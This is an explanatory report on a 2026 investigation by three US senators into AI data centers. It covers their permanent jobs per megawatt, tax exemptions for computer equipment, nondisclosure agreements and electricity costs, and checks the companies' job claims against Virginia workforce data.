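# The 2026 Senate Report on Data Center Jobs, Tax Breaks and Secrecy

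## The investigation and what it found

In October 2026, the offices of three Democratic US senators, Elizabeth Warren (Massachusetts), Richard Blumenthal (Connecticut) and Chris Van Hollen (Maryland), published a report on the data centers that technology companies are building for artificial intelligence (AI). The senators accuse the companies of misleading the public about what the projects cost and what surrounding communities get in return. Popli (2026) first reported the story in TIME on 8 October, in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers*, and Warren's office issued a press release the next day.

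Three of the claims concern jobs and the tax revenue that states give up to attract them. Some companies told the investigators that a data center, once running, has about one permanent worker for every megawatt of electricity it needs, so a large site of 100 megawatts would support about 100 permanent jobs. Several companies declined to give full staffing figures. The largest tax benefit for developers may be the exemption from sales tax on computer equipment, rather than the better-known breaks on property tax. Much of that equipment is GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. The public learned of these claims mainly through the press, including Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers* and InternetUA's *Сенат США поставив під сумнів вигоди дата-центрів для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the TIME article.

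### Data centers, megawatts and the companies that run them

A data center is a building or campus of computers with its own power and cooling equipment. Scott (2026), in the Rockefeller Institute of Government policy brief *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, attributes the growing demand for data centers to generative AI, cryptocurrency and cloud storage.

The industry usually states a data center's size in megawatts, which measure power, the rate at which a site can draw electricity. A megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. The senators' investigators compared a 100-megawatt site to 100,000 households, which implies a steady one kilowatt per home, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. That is somewhat low for an American household but in the right range.

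Companies do not all count the same megawatts, which can affect a ratio of workers to megawatts. A site needs electricity for its computers and also for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches the computers. In their letters to the senators, Google (2026) reported an average of 1.09 for its large sites and Equinix reported 1.39 across its fleet. Out of every 100 megawatts drawn, Google would have about 92 for computing and Equinix about 72. A site may also draw less power than it has capacity for. InternetUA ties the one-worker ratio to a data center's electricity demand and Tom's Hardware ties it to capacity, so the ratio for a half-empty building would differ considerably depending on which measure was used.

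Four of the seven companies in the inquiry are hyperscale operators, which run very large data centers for their own services. Google's services include Search, Gmail, Maps, its cloud business and its AI model Gemini. Equinix and Digital Realty are mainly colocation operators, which rent out space, power, cooling and security to customers who bring their own computers. Equinix told the senators that its colocation sites in the United States average about 10 megawatts, with none above 35, and that hundreds of customers may share one building. The two categories overlap, because Equinix also has a joint venture that builds larger facilities, where one or a few cloud companies may lease tens or even hundreds of megawatts.

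CoreWeave fits neither description well. It sells AI computing to other businesses, told the senators that it is "not a hyperscale technology conglomerate", and houses much of its equipment in buildings it does not own.

| Company | Kind of operator | Scale, as the company described it to the senators | Date of reply (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Hyperscale | No count of sites; one AI cluster with nearly 500,000 chips | 16 January |
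| Google | Hyperscale | Sites on four continents; no count | 12 January |
| Meta | Hyperscale | 26 US data centers, operating or under construction | 14 January |
| Microsoft | Hyperscale | Sites in at least 11 US states; no count | 12 January |
| CoreWeave | AI cloud company | 41 data centers, about 590 megawatts | 12 January |
| Digital Realty | Colocation | More than 300 data centers worldwide, over 100 of them in the US; nearly 3 gigawatts of computing capacity worldwide | 12 January |
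| Equinix | Colocation, with some hyperscale leasing | More than 270 data centers worldwide | 12 January |

The type of operator affects both the job count and who benefits from a tax break. In a colocation building, the landlord's technicians and guards work alongside the tenants' employees and contractors, so a headcount from the landlord alone may miss some of the workforce. The tenant also usually buys the chips, and so benefits when a state exempts them from sales tax.

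Data centers also vary widely in size. The senators' 100-megawatt example is about as large as ten average Equinix colocation sites combined. Meta's planned 4,500-megawatt campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is 45 times as large as the example.

### From electricity bills to jobs

The inquiry began with electricity prices. On 15 December 2025 the three senators wrote to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix. The next day the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role* (2025) announced an investigation into how much data centers were driving up consumers' electricity costs.

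The senators argued that utilities spend billions of dollars on power plants and transmission lines for data centers and then recover the money through rates that every customer pays. Warren's office cited an estimate by the utility Indiana Michigan Power that new plants to meet data center demand in its region would cost $17 billion. A New York Times article that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) reposted also describes a worry that other customers would have to cover the costs if the AI boom ended. The companies had until 12 January 2026 to answer.

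The December announcement does not mention employment. The letters asked about taxes from the start, but only as a side question. TechRepublic's *Elizabeth Warren, Other Senators Probe Whether AI Data Centers Are Driving Up* (2025) reports that the senators asked about "tax deductions or other financial incentives" and about spending on lobbying. The replies suggest how the letters were organized. CoreWeave and Equinix both grouped their answers under electricity use, costs to consumers and future sites, and neither had a heading for jobs. CoreWeave covered government incentives in a single sentence under future sites.

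The companies brought up jobs themselves. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Digital Realty all cited employment as a benefit of their investment, usually putting construction jobs in the thousands and describing permanent jobs more vaguely. None of the seven companies gave the number of permanent workers at a particular site or per megawatt. Their answers on taxes were brief. Google wrote that local governments reduce real estate and personal property taxes for a set period, but did not mention sales tax.

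Warren's office published the replies on 22 January 2026. Its announcement, *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), combined claims of success with complaints. The senators cited as progress Google's commitment to paying for all the electricity it uses and to "contributing to other costs associated with growth", and support from Microsoft, CoreWeave and Equinix for separate rate classes for data centers. (A rate class is a group of customers whom a utility charges under the same rules.) Google had called such a class discriminatory in December 2024.

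But the companies had not answered the questions about their contracts with utilities, including the rates they pay, and the senators said they would continue their investigation. Axios' *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* (2026) also reported that the companies had promised to pay their share without explaining how. Warren complained that the companies were making local communities sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid signers to reveal details of a project. These agreements became one of the main subjects of the October report.

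Two of the senators also raised related questions with government agencies that spring. On 26 March, Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, to make data centers report their energy use every year (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The agency replied that it planned a mandatory survey. In April, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted that the agency's existing pilot surveys, in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and District of Columbia area, were voluntary and covered only a fraction of the country's data centers. On 31 March, Blumenthal (2026) wrote to public utility commissions, the state bodies that regulate electricity prices, about communities that had mobilized against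 data centers over pollution and higher bills.

Meanwhile the three offices kept investigating the companies. InternetUA reports that investigators requested information from them and interviewed employees. The staffing ratio must come from this later stage, since it is in none of the January letters. So the investigators asked about permanent jobs after the companies had cited employment as a reason to welcome data centers, and the question was fair. The ratio, the best-known number in the report, therefore came from an inquiry that began as a study of something else. Press accounts describe a year-long investigation, but the report came a little under ten months after the first letters.

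### What "Senate investigation" means here

The offices of three Democratic senators conducted the investigation while their party was in the minority. The report is not a finding of the Senate or of one of its committees, and no Republican signed it. However, TIME called the work a Senate investigation, Tom's Hardware wrote that the US Senate had been conducting it, and Warren's office had used the phrase "this Senate investigation" in January.

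The distinction matters in practice because the Senate's formal powers of inquiry belong to its committees and subcommittees. They can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, and the majority party largely controls whether they do. A senator acting alone can only request information. Blumenthal signed his March letters to the utility commissions as Ranking Member, the title of the senior minority-party member of a committee or subcommittee. That position gives him staff and some standing, but he cannot subpoena a company on his own.

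The companies appear to have answered voluntarily. The December letters set a deadline but named no penalty. Amazon replied four days late and Meta two, and neither apologized. Companies declined questions on ordinary commercial grounds. CoreWeave cited standard confidentiality provisions in its contracts, and Microsoft said site-level energy figures could raise problems with customer security and trade secrets. CoreWeave and Equinix offered to brief the senators' staff instead, and Equinix said its briefings would be confidential.

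Google wrote that the terms of its energy supply agreements are mostly confidential, but that the confidentiality clauses allow disclosures required by law. A subpoena might therefore have obtained the terms that Google did not disclose in response to a letter.

The ratio of one worker per megawatt comes from the companies that chose to give a number. They have reason to make their sites look like large employers, so a figure this low is more believable from them than it would be from a critic. The figure is less certain to hold for the companies that didn't answer. They could have fewer workers per megawatt, or more, or their lawyers may simply have preferred not to give senators numbers. InternetUA also reports the ratio for permanent staff without separating employees from contractors, and data centers rely on both.

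The written answers also call for caution, because each company gave its own position and the evidence that suited it, and nobody answered under oath. Executives in charge of government relations or public policy signed six of the seven January letters, and the president of Equinix's Americas business signed the other. The senators' side calls for the same caution, because no opposing party helped write the questions or choose what to publish.

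The senators were also fighting over legislation. In September 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill would have states consider standards requiring large electricity users, including data centers, to pay the extra costs of generating and delivering their power. Senate Democrats blocked it on 30 September, arguing that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The report came out eight days later, and its findings on electricity supported the argument that voluntary promises and mild standards would not be enough. The senators' stake in the legislation is a reason to look for independent evidence on each finding, though it does not make the findings wrong.

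### The findings

The 9 October press release, the opening of which appeared on Targeted News Service, said that the companies were not paying their full costs and would continue to use nondisclosure agreements and seek tax breaks. It quoted the report as finding that the industry "is bulldozing local communities". News outlets differ on how strongly they word the accusation of deception. According to TIME, the senators argue that major technology firms are misleading the public. InternetUA says the firms may be misleading the public, and Tom's Hardware says some developers have done so. The difference matters because the investigators mostly describe omissions, and a company that gives a true figure for construction jobs but leaves out the permanent ones has not said anything false.

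The investigators found that developers emphasize construction jobs when they ask for incentives. Those jobs end when the building is finished. Several companies would not give complete figures for their permanent workforce. Some of those that did put it at roughly one worker per megawatt.

**Taxes.** The investigators concluded that sales tax exemptions for computer equipment may be worth more to developers than the property tax breaks that local governments negotiate site by site. Public debate often focuses on property tax. They estimated that GPUs make up about 39 percent of the cost of an average one-gigawatt AI data center. If that is right, a state that exempts computer equipment gives up sales tax on well over a third of the project's cost, before counting any other machines. The estimate is for the largest class of AI data center, though, and does not apply well to a 10-megawatt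 colocation building full of ordinary servers.

None of the seven companies accepted the principle that it should pay for new power infrastructure that would not be needed without its data center. The companies said they were willing to cover the direct costs of serving their sites, but argued that new power plants and lines could benefit other customers too. They had already said publicly in January where they thought their responsibility ended. Google, for example, had promised to pay for new infrastructure "directly attributable" to its growth, which leaves room to argue over what is attributable.

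The investigators used the example of a power plant in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta plans to build a $50 billion data center. Entergy, the local utility, wants to buy the plant. Analysts believe Meta's project is the main reason for the purchase, which by one estimate could add $8 to $13 to the average Entergy customer's monthly bill. The data center would need about four times as much electricity as New Orleans uses at its peak. Meta denied that its project was responsible for the cost.

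Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft regularly sought nondisclosure agreements while developing projects, which the investigators believed limited public scrutiny of deals over taxes, electricity rates and public infrastructure. Microsoft told them it would stop requiring these agreements from local governments, and Amazon announced a similar policy. Google and Meta would not stop using them at the local level. The press release's statement that the companies "Will Continue Using NDAs" is therefore too sweeping for at least two of the seven companies.

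The senators' main demand, set out in their first letters, was that data centers pay a larger share up front, both for their future energy use and for the grid upgrades built specifically to serve them. Van Hollen said in January that he had introduced a bill to make data centers cover the cost of the energy they need. The principle that the seven companies declined to accept is a stricter form of the same idea. Warren's effort with Hawley would also make it compulsory to report energy use, but not jobs or tax benefits, the parts of the October report that depend most on what companies are willing to disclose.

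Support for making data centers pay for the power and grid improvements they need extends beyond the three senators who wrote the report. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would require AI companies and data center developers to cover those costs. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists two of the report's authors, Warren and Van Hollen, among the 25 opponents, but not the third, Blumenthal. The vote was procedural, and most of the bill is about faster federal approval for energy and infrastructure projects, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote against the data center provision.

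## What companies say about data center jobs

Technology companies' public claims about data center jobs in 2025 and 2026 range from a job count for one Missouri county to totals for the whole United States. Some do not fit the senators' description of developers who stress construction work and say little about permanent staff.

### Claims about particular sites

Amazon gave job counts when it announced projects in Pennsylvania in 2025 and in Montgomery County, Missouri, in June 2026. The Missouri Department of Economic Development published its own announcement of the Missouri project, *Amazon Investing $10 Billion in Montgomery County*, and Quartz (2026) reported Amazon's announcement. Meta, Microsoft and CoreWeave made broader claims in their January letters to the senators. *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, a magazine article by Bahar and Wright, lists construction and permanent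 jobs at an older Meta site in Nebraska beneath a company photograph. Oracle, a cloud company outside the senators' inquiry, published its own figures in March 2026 in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, a blog post by Pitcock (2026), one of its senior vice presidents.

| Company | Date and place | Construction jobs | Jobs once running | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025, Pennsylvania | No separate figure; "thousands more" jobs in the supply chain | 1,250 "high-skilled jobs" | Jobs once running |
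| Amazon | June 2026, Montgomery County, Missouri | Thousands | About 400 | Jobs once running |
| Meta | Papillion, Nebraska (begun in 2017) | More than 1,300 at the peak | More than 300 | Construction |
| Meta | January 2026, three sites begun in 2025 | 3,800 in total | No figure for these sites | Construction |
| Microsoft | January 2026, no site named | Thousands | Hundreds | Construction |
| CoreWeave | January 2026, 41 data centers | No figure | "Hundreds of jobs", type not stated | Only one figure |
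| Oracle (outside the inquiry) | March 2026, five sites in four states | From 2,500 to more than 8,000 per site | Nearly 8,000 in total | Construction |

Amazon's two announcements are the clearest exceptions to the senators' complaint. Both gave enough information to calculate the investment per job. In Missouri, Amazon announced a $10 billion investment and 400 permanent jobs, or about $25 million per job. In Pennsylvania, it announced an investment of at least $20 billion and 1,250 jobs, or at least $16 million per job. Amazon was vaguer in its January letter to the senators. It mentioned the Pennsylvania investment but not the 1,250 jobs, and wrote that its data centers create "thousands of high-skilled jobs".

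Meta's letter comes closest to what the senators describe. Meta gave an exact figure for construction work at the three data centers it began in 2025, but for permanent work it gave only "thousands of operational jobs" across all its running sites. At the Nebraska site, construction employed more than four times as many people at its peak as operations do now. The same ratio at the three newer sites would mean a little under 900 permanent jobs, though the actual number may be quite different. Meta referred the senators to its website for information about jobs at each location.

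Microsoft wrote that its data centers "employ hundreds of technicians, mechanical and electrical engineers, and other professionals" once they are running, which could describe a typical site or the whole company. A typical site is more likely, because a company with data centers in at least 11 states probably employs more than a few hundred people in them. Even then, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large a typical site is.

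Only CoreWeave gave the senators both a rough job count, "hundreds," and a power figure, roughly 590 megawatts. If "hundreds" means 200 to 999 jobs, that is 0.3 to 1.7 jobs per megawatt, a range that includes the senators' ratio of one worker per megawatt. However, CoreWeave may not have counted the staff of the landlords who own many of its buildings, and it did not separate employees from contractors.

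Oracle's claim sounds much larger. Pitcock wrote that a site typically employs more than a thousand people "as operations begin, grow, and evolve over time", and that Oracle expects to hire nearly 8,000 across Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin. He names five sites in those states, which would average about 1,600 workers each. At the senators' ratio of one worker per megawatt, each site would need about 1,600 megawatts. Some planned AI campuses are larger than that, including Meta's in Louisiana, so Oracle's claim and the senators' ratio could both be true. Pitcock doesn't give the sites' capacity in megawatts or say when a site should reach a thousand workers.

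### State and national totals

Other claims cover so many workers that they are of little use for judging a single data center. NetChoice, a technology trade group outside the inquiry, says in its 2026 fact sheet *Data Centers Provide Americans With Good Jobs* that the industry directly employs more than a million Americans. It adds that each of these jobs supports another 4.5 elsewhere in the economy, for a total of 5.5 million jobs in 2024. A reader could easily take the first figure for a count of permanent staff because it appears under the heading "Operations Phase", but NetChoice describes these workers as "building and running" the infrastructure.

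In its January letter, Digital Realty said the data center industry directly employed more than 600,000 people nationwide in 2023, but it did not give its own headcount. Growth from 600,000 workers to more than a million in a year would be a two-thirds increase, so the two figures probably use different definitions.

Amazon also cites its total workforce in a state when it promotes data centers there. In an account of its community program, it mentions more than 45,000 employees across Virginia when discussing both its data centers and HQ2, its second headquarters. In the Pennsylvania announcement, it counted 27,000 full-time and part-time jobs "across various facilities". Amazon told the senators that more than $30 billion of investment in Oregon since 2012 had supported over 7,400 jobs a year. That figure is an annual average that can include jobs at suppliers and local businesses, so it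 does not show how many people work inside the data centers.

The industry also advertises directly to voters. *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (Levy and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, has spent more than $10 million on advertisements in ten states. The data center company QTS and Build American AI, a group that does not disclose its donors, started their own campaigns in 2026.

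### The companies' case

The companies argue that the jobs are good and open to people without a university degree. NetChoice puts average pay for entry-level technicians at over $100,000 a year, which is high for work that high school and trade school graduates can learn on the job. The fact sheet does not explain how NetChoice calculated the average. The group also says these jobs let young people in rural areas stay in their hometowns. CoreWeave told the senators that it designed many of its roles for people early in their careers or from "non-traditional backgrounds". Oracle recruits military veterans and their spouses, and supports a 12-week technician course at Saint Martin's University.

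Some companies also support job training. Amazon works with community colleges in Indiana, Mississippi and Oregon, and told the senators that it had hired everyone in its latest pre-apprenticeship class in Virginia, but did not say how large the class was. Microsoft runs a Datacenter Academy with community colleges and vocational schools, and Equinix and Digital Realty pay for internships. These programs can help local people get jobs that might otherwise go to outsiders, but they do not change the number of jobs at a site.

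Tax revenue is probably the companies' best argument, because it does not depend on a large workforce. Amazon told the senators that it paid $542.9 million in property taxes on its facilities in Virginia in 2024, a figure that may include warehouses and offices. In Morrow County, Oregon, it said its taxes and fees equaled 33 percent of the county's tax base. Montgomery County, Missouri, expects hundreds of millions of dollars in new property tax revenue over 25 years. A site with few workers also adds few children to the local schools, so a county can gain revenue without providing many new services. But the argument is much weaker where the state or county has given up a large share of the tax.

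In autumn 2026 three of the companies offered more money. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Pledges Leave Grid-Cost Dispute Unresolved* (2026) sets out the terms:

- On 2 October Amazon promised over $1 billion across five years through a program called Built Together, on top of its existing community spending. The money is for education, job training, affordability, conservation and local priorities.
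- Google expects to invest $1 billion in local programs through the end of 2027.
- Meta's Future is for Everyone Fund promises $1 billion for education and community projects, with no timetable.

The three pledges are large compared with what the companies gave before. Meta told the senators in January that it had made 2,400 grants to schools and nonprofits near its US data centers, worth just over $58 million in all. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Levy and Huamani, and the three pledges together come to about half of one percent of that.

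Google also promised to pay full real property taxes on the land and buildings of every new campus. The promise does not cover personal property tax, which many places charge on equipment such as computers. Local governments also reduce that tax for data centers.

The companies had practical reasons to be generous. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted 45 projects worth nearly $68 billion that opponents blocked or delayed between April and June 2026, according to EconoTimes. The midterm elections were also approaching, and in August the Senate Republicans' campaign organization had warned the industry to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". Some residents were not persuaded. Sam Burleigh, who helped start a group opposing a possible Amazon-backed project in Montour County, Pennsylvania, told Levy and Huamani that the company's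 commitments were "propaganda".

### Replies to the October report

None of the seven companies appears to have publicly answered the senators' findings on permanent jobs. Amazon's Built Together announcement came six days before TIME first reported the story, so it was not a reply. The statements that followed the report mostly concern secrecy.

Google changed its position the most. The investigators had found it unwilling to give up nondisclosure agreements at the local level, but by 22 October it had stopped requiring government officials to sign them, as had Amazon and Microsoft, according to Levy and Huamani. EconoTimes describes Google's change as a promise to end the agreements and writes that Microsoft is working with officials to terminate existing ones. Google's head of community development, Devi Thomas, would not call the opposition a "backlash" and said that early public consultation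 was becoming more important.

Meta disputed the finding on power costs in Louisiana. On secrecy, its vice president of public policy, Lindsay Elin, said only that the company was reviewing its use of nondisclosure agreements. CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix do not appear to have replied publicly to the report.

### Three meanings of "misleading"

Critics who call a job claim misleading may mean that the number is false, that it is true but lacks context, or that the company would not answer questions, and each charge needs different evidence.

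A critic needs a reliable count to show that a number is false. Most claims for individual sites are forecasts, which can turn out wrong without having been dishonest. Amazon gave no date for building or opening the Missouri campus, so nobody can yet check its claim of 400 jobs there. Oracle's claim is easier to test because its site in Abilene, Texas, is already partly running and someone could count the workers. NetChoice's figure of one million jobs is relevant here only if readers take it to mean permanent operating jobs. It might be accurate as a count of everyone who builds and runs data centers.

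In January 2026, the environmental group Food & Water Watch called the industry's economic promises "misleading." It compared job growth in one Virginia employment category with the data center capacity that the utility Dominion Energy had connected over two years, and calculated 1.12 new jobs per megawatt. The low ratio is a reason to doubt large promises in general, but the group did not compare any company's forecast for a site with the number of people who later worked there.

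More of the claims are open to the criticism that they lack context. Meta's figure of 3,800 construction jobs may be accurate, but it gives little idea of how many jobs three communities will have once construction ends. Amazon's count of 45,000 employees in Virginia includes many who do not work in data centers, and Digital Realty's national total does not show how many people the company itself employs. The Missouri announcement of "thousands" of construction jobs does not specify how long each would last. However, Amazon in Missouri and Oracle gave figures for both construction and permanent jobs, so readers could compare them.

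Google and Equinix left job figures out of their January letters, but the inquiry was then about electricity, so the omission was hardly a refusal. Investigators later asked about permanent staff, and accounts of the response differ. InternetUA writes that several companies declined to provide comprehensive data, while Tom's Hardware writes that many developers allegedly refused to share the number of permanent jobs. A company that gave a partial figure would fit only the first description. Companies may also have commercial or security reasons for withholding a headcount. Neither outlet names the companies that declined, so it is unclear whether Amazon, for example, withheld from the senators the kind of figure it had announced in Missouri.

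## How many people it takes to run a data center

Most people who work in a running data center maintain its electrical and cooling equipment, replace failed computers or guard the building. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), describes this workforce in detail, based on more than 250 interviews and employment data from companies that use the state's tax exemption. Virginia has the largest data center market in the world.

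About half the full-time workers in a typical building work for the data center company or, in a colocation building, for its tenants. They include facility managers, engineers, data technicians and maintenance staff. The other half are contractors, such as electricians, pipefitters and security guards. Cleaners usually work for contractors too. JLARC puts average pay for both employees and contractors at about $100,000 a year. The trade group NetChoice claims that entry-level technicians earn more than that, which looks high because JLARC's average includes managers and engineers.

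Some of these jobs require someone on duty at every hour of the day. A week has 168 hours, so each such post needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Holidays, sickness and training take up perhaps eight weeks of each person's year, which raises the number to about five. A hundred workers could fill about 20 of these posts if they all worked shifts, but managers and many maintenance contractors work ordinary daytime hours. If 30 of the 100 did so, the other 70 could keep 14 posts filled around the clock.

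A data center's staff grows more slowly than its power capacity. A site needs a guarded gate and a control room whether it draws 20 megawatts or 100. The technicians' workload depends mainly on how many machines they maintain and how often those machines break. Because GPUs use more power than ordinary processors, a site can draw far more electricity without many more machines. Operators also install larger transformers, generators and cooling units as sites grow, and one person can inspect a large unit about as quickly as a small one. JLARC reports that companies build several data centers on one campus partly to consolidate operations. This can mean sharing staff between buildings.

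Larger data centers still need more workers. A data center has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that workers must replace as they fail, and companies reconfigure the power and cooling systems when they install new computers. But data centers create about one hundredth as many jobs as other industries for the same amount of power, according to a report by the utility Indiana Michigan Power cited in AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*.

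### The ratio and the 100,000 homes

Neither Tom's Hardware nor InternetUA names the companies behind the senators' ratio of one permanent worker per megawatt, or reports whether the ratio includes contractors. If contractors are half the workforce, as in a typical Virginia building, leaving them out would halve the ratio.

The investigators compare the 100 jobs with the electricity use of 100,000 homes, but the number of homes is somewhat exaggerated. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. The average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so that electricity would supply a little over 80,000 homes. Homes in Virginia use more. Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Jobs* (2026) calculates that one megawatt supplies about 700 of them, so a 100-megawatt site uses as much electricity as about 70,000 Virginia homes.

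JLARC's comparison gives a much lower number, about 40,000 homes per 100 megawatts. It equates the 5,050 megawatts that Virginia's data centers use with the needs of about 2 million households. The 5,050 megawatts is a forecast of peak load, so JLARC probably compared it with what homes draw at their busiest hours rather than on average. JLARC also says that a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts, so 100 megawatts would supply a city of 100,000 people, which has fewer than 100,000 homes.

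All of these figures assume that the data center runs at full power. One that runs below capacity would use as much electricity as fewer homes. This makes the contrast between electricity and jobs a little less stark, but does not change the number of workers.

### Testing the ratio in Virginia

Virginia is the best place to test the ratio because it has estimates of both its data center workforce and the power its data centers use. JLARC's staff estimated that employees and contractors held over 8,000 full-time jobs in the fiscal year that ended in June 2023. Dividing those jobs by the estimated power use of 5,050 megawatts gives about 1.6 workers per megawatt.

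Employees alone come to about 0.9 per megawatt. University of Virginia researchers, whom JLARC commissioned to model the industry's economic impact, put direct employees at 4,400. That is an annual average for the three fiscal years to June 2023, while the power figure is a forecast for 2024. The industry was growing quickly, so the true ratio was probably closer to one.

The companies' answer therefore fits Virginia's figures well if they counted only employees. At Virginia's average, a 100-megawatt site would have about 60 more full-time workers than the senators' example, and most of the difference would be guards, electricians and other contractors. A resident looking for work would reasonably count those jobs as permanent.

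The best-known staffing figure from JLARC's study implies a higher ratio. Data center representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet. Some distribution centers have one worker for every 650 square feet, which would be about 385 people in the same space. JLARC does not say how much power the typical data center uses, but Virginia's 63 million square feet of data centers average about 80 watts per square foot. At that density, the building would draw 20 megawatts and have 2.5 workers per megawatt.

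One worker per 5,000 square feet is probably too high an estimate for Virginia as a whole. Across all of the state's data centers, it would mean 12,600 workers, about 50% more than JLARC's own estimate. The representatives may have been describing well-staffed buildings, or some of the state's newer space may not have been fully staffed yet.

Food & Water Watch, which wants a national moratorium on new data centers, produced several lower figures. It added up the jobs that companies had announced since 1990 to the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state's business recruitment agency. The total was 5,400, or about 1.1 per megawatt. This figure is accurate only if every data center is still open and employs as many people as its owner announced. The agency's records may also miss some sites and expansions. Food & Water Watch used federal employment data to account for these and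 estimated that there were 7,600 workers in 2024, or 1.5 per megawatt.

The group also estimated that as few as 23,000 people worked in data centers nationwide in 2024. It scaled up its Virginia estimate, assuming that Virginia has about 33 percent of the country's data center capacity and that sites elsewhere have the same number of workers per megawatt. The national estimate therefore also implies about 1.5 workers per megawatt, but it isn't independent evidence for that ratio. If other states have more small colocation buildings, the national workforce could be considerably larger.

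The Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry group whose sponsors include Amazon and Dominion Energy, estimated that Virginia's data centers employed 12,140 people through 2023. Food & Water Watch argues that this total includes workers at other technology businesses in the same federal employment category, such as cybersecurity firms. Food & Water Watch got a similar number by counting every job in the category, which makes its objection fairly convincing.

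| Estimate for Virginia | Workers | Workers per megawatt | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLARC, direct employees | 4,400 | 0.9 | Employees only |
| Announced jobs, added up by Food & Water Watch | 5,400 | 1.1 | Jobs companies said they would create |
| Food & Water Watch, adjusted estimate | 7,600 | 1.5 | Permanent jobs; contractors not specified |
| JLARC, all full-time workers | Over 8,000 | 1.6 | Employees and contractors |
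| Northern Virginia Technology Council | 12,140 | 2.4 | Probably some workers outside data centers |
| JLARC, typical building | 50 | About 2.5, at the state's average power density | Employees and contractors |

JLARC's study also gives a figure of 15,000 operations jobs, but only 4,400 of these are data center employees. The rest are at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their wages. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from a research center at George Mason University, calls all 15,000 "permanent operations jobs" and adds that there are about 50 per site. Dividing 15,000 by the state's roughly 340 data center buildings gives 44, which seems to agree with the brief's figure, but the 44 includes the jobs outside data centers. The brief is otherwise careful about job figures and criticizes both sides of the debate for quoting either the construction total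 or the operating total without the other.

The Virginia averages also combine old buildings with new ones, and newer capacity seems to need fewer people. JLARC found that data centers added more than 800 full-time jobs in fiscal 2023, and Dominion connected 933 megawatts of data centers in calendar 2023, according to Food & Water Watch. That suggests a little under 0.9 new jobs per megawatt, compared with 1.6 for the whole industry. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap by only six months and a company may hire some of its staff after the power is connected. Food & Water Watch's figure for new capacity, 1.12 jobs per megawatt, is also below the state average, even though it includes every new job in the broader federal category.

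### Smaller and shared buildings

At a small site, filling the round-the-clock posts alone can take more than one worker per megawatt. Equinix's American colocation sites average about 10 megawatts. At one worker per megawatt, such a site would have 10 people, enough to keep two posts filled at all hours. One guard and one technician might manage on a quiet night, but nobody would be left to do daytime maintenance or help customers. Keeping four posts filled would take about 20 people, or two per megawatt.

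Colocation also involves more kinds of work. JLARC says these buildings often have 20 or more tenants. Some of the tenants' staff may visit only occasionally, so a count of full-time workers would miss them.

*Not All Data Centers Are Created Equal* (2026), a study by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found that colocation operators employ more than ten times as many people per square foot as hyperscale operators, partly because they serve customers on the premises. On-site sales and customer support staff make up 11 percent of colocation operators' employees, compared with 0.8 percent at hyperscale companies. Engineers make up almost 60 percent of the hyperscale companies' entire workforce, and many of them can work from headquarters or remotely.

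The comparison is per square foot, so the gap per megawatt could differ. It would be wider if hyperscale buildings use more power per square foot, as buildings full of AI chips generally do. A community might still get more jobs from a hyperscale campus because of its size. Revelio Labs says colocation campuses typically cover about 100,000 square feet, while hyperscale data centers can exceed 2.5 million. With 25 times the space and a tenth of the workers per square foot, the larger site would have about two and a half times as many workers.

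The size of Revelio's gap is doubtful, though. The company applied its employment rates to more than 700 data centers under construction and forecast between 700,000 and 2.5 million new on-site jobs. Even the low end is about 1,000 jobs per data center, or 20 times the number in JLARC's typical building. Revelio may have counted many employees who work elsewhere as on-site staff. Its finding that colocation needs more people is plausible because it involves more on-site service, but Revelio's rates are not reliable enough to predict staffing at a particular site.

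Georgia's figures are less useful for testing the ratio than they first appear. State auditors reported in December 2025 that data centers had created 5,471 operations jobs, then issued a correction in January, according to Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB (2026). The revised summary, Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), credits the state's sales tax exemption with 1,641 operations jobs. The smaller number is the 30 percent of those jobs that auditors attributed to the exemption, because they had concluded that 70 percent of the data centers would have existed without it.

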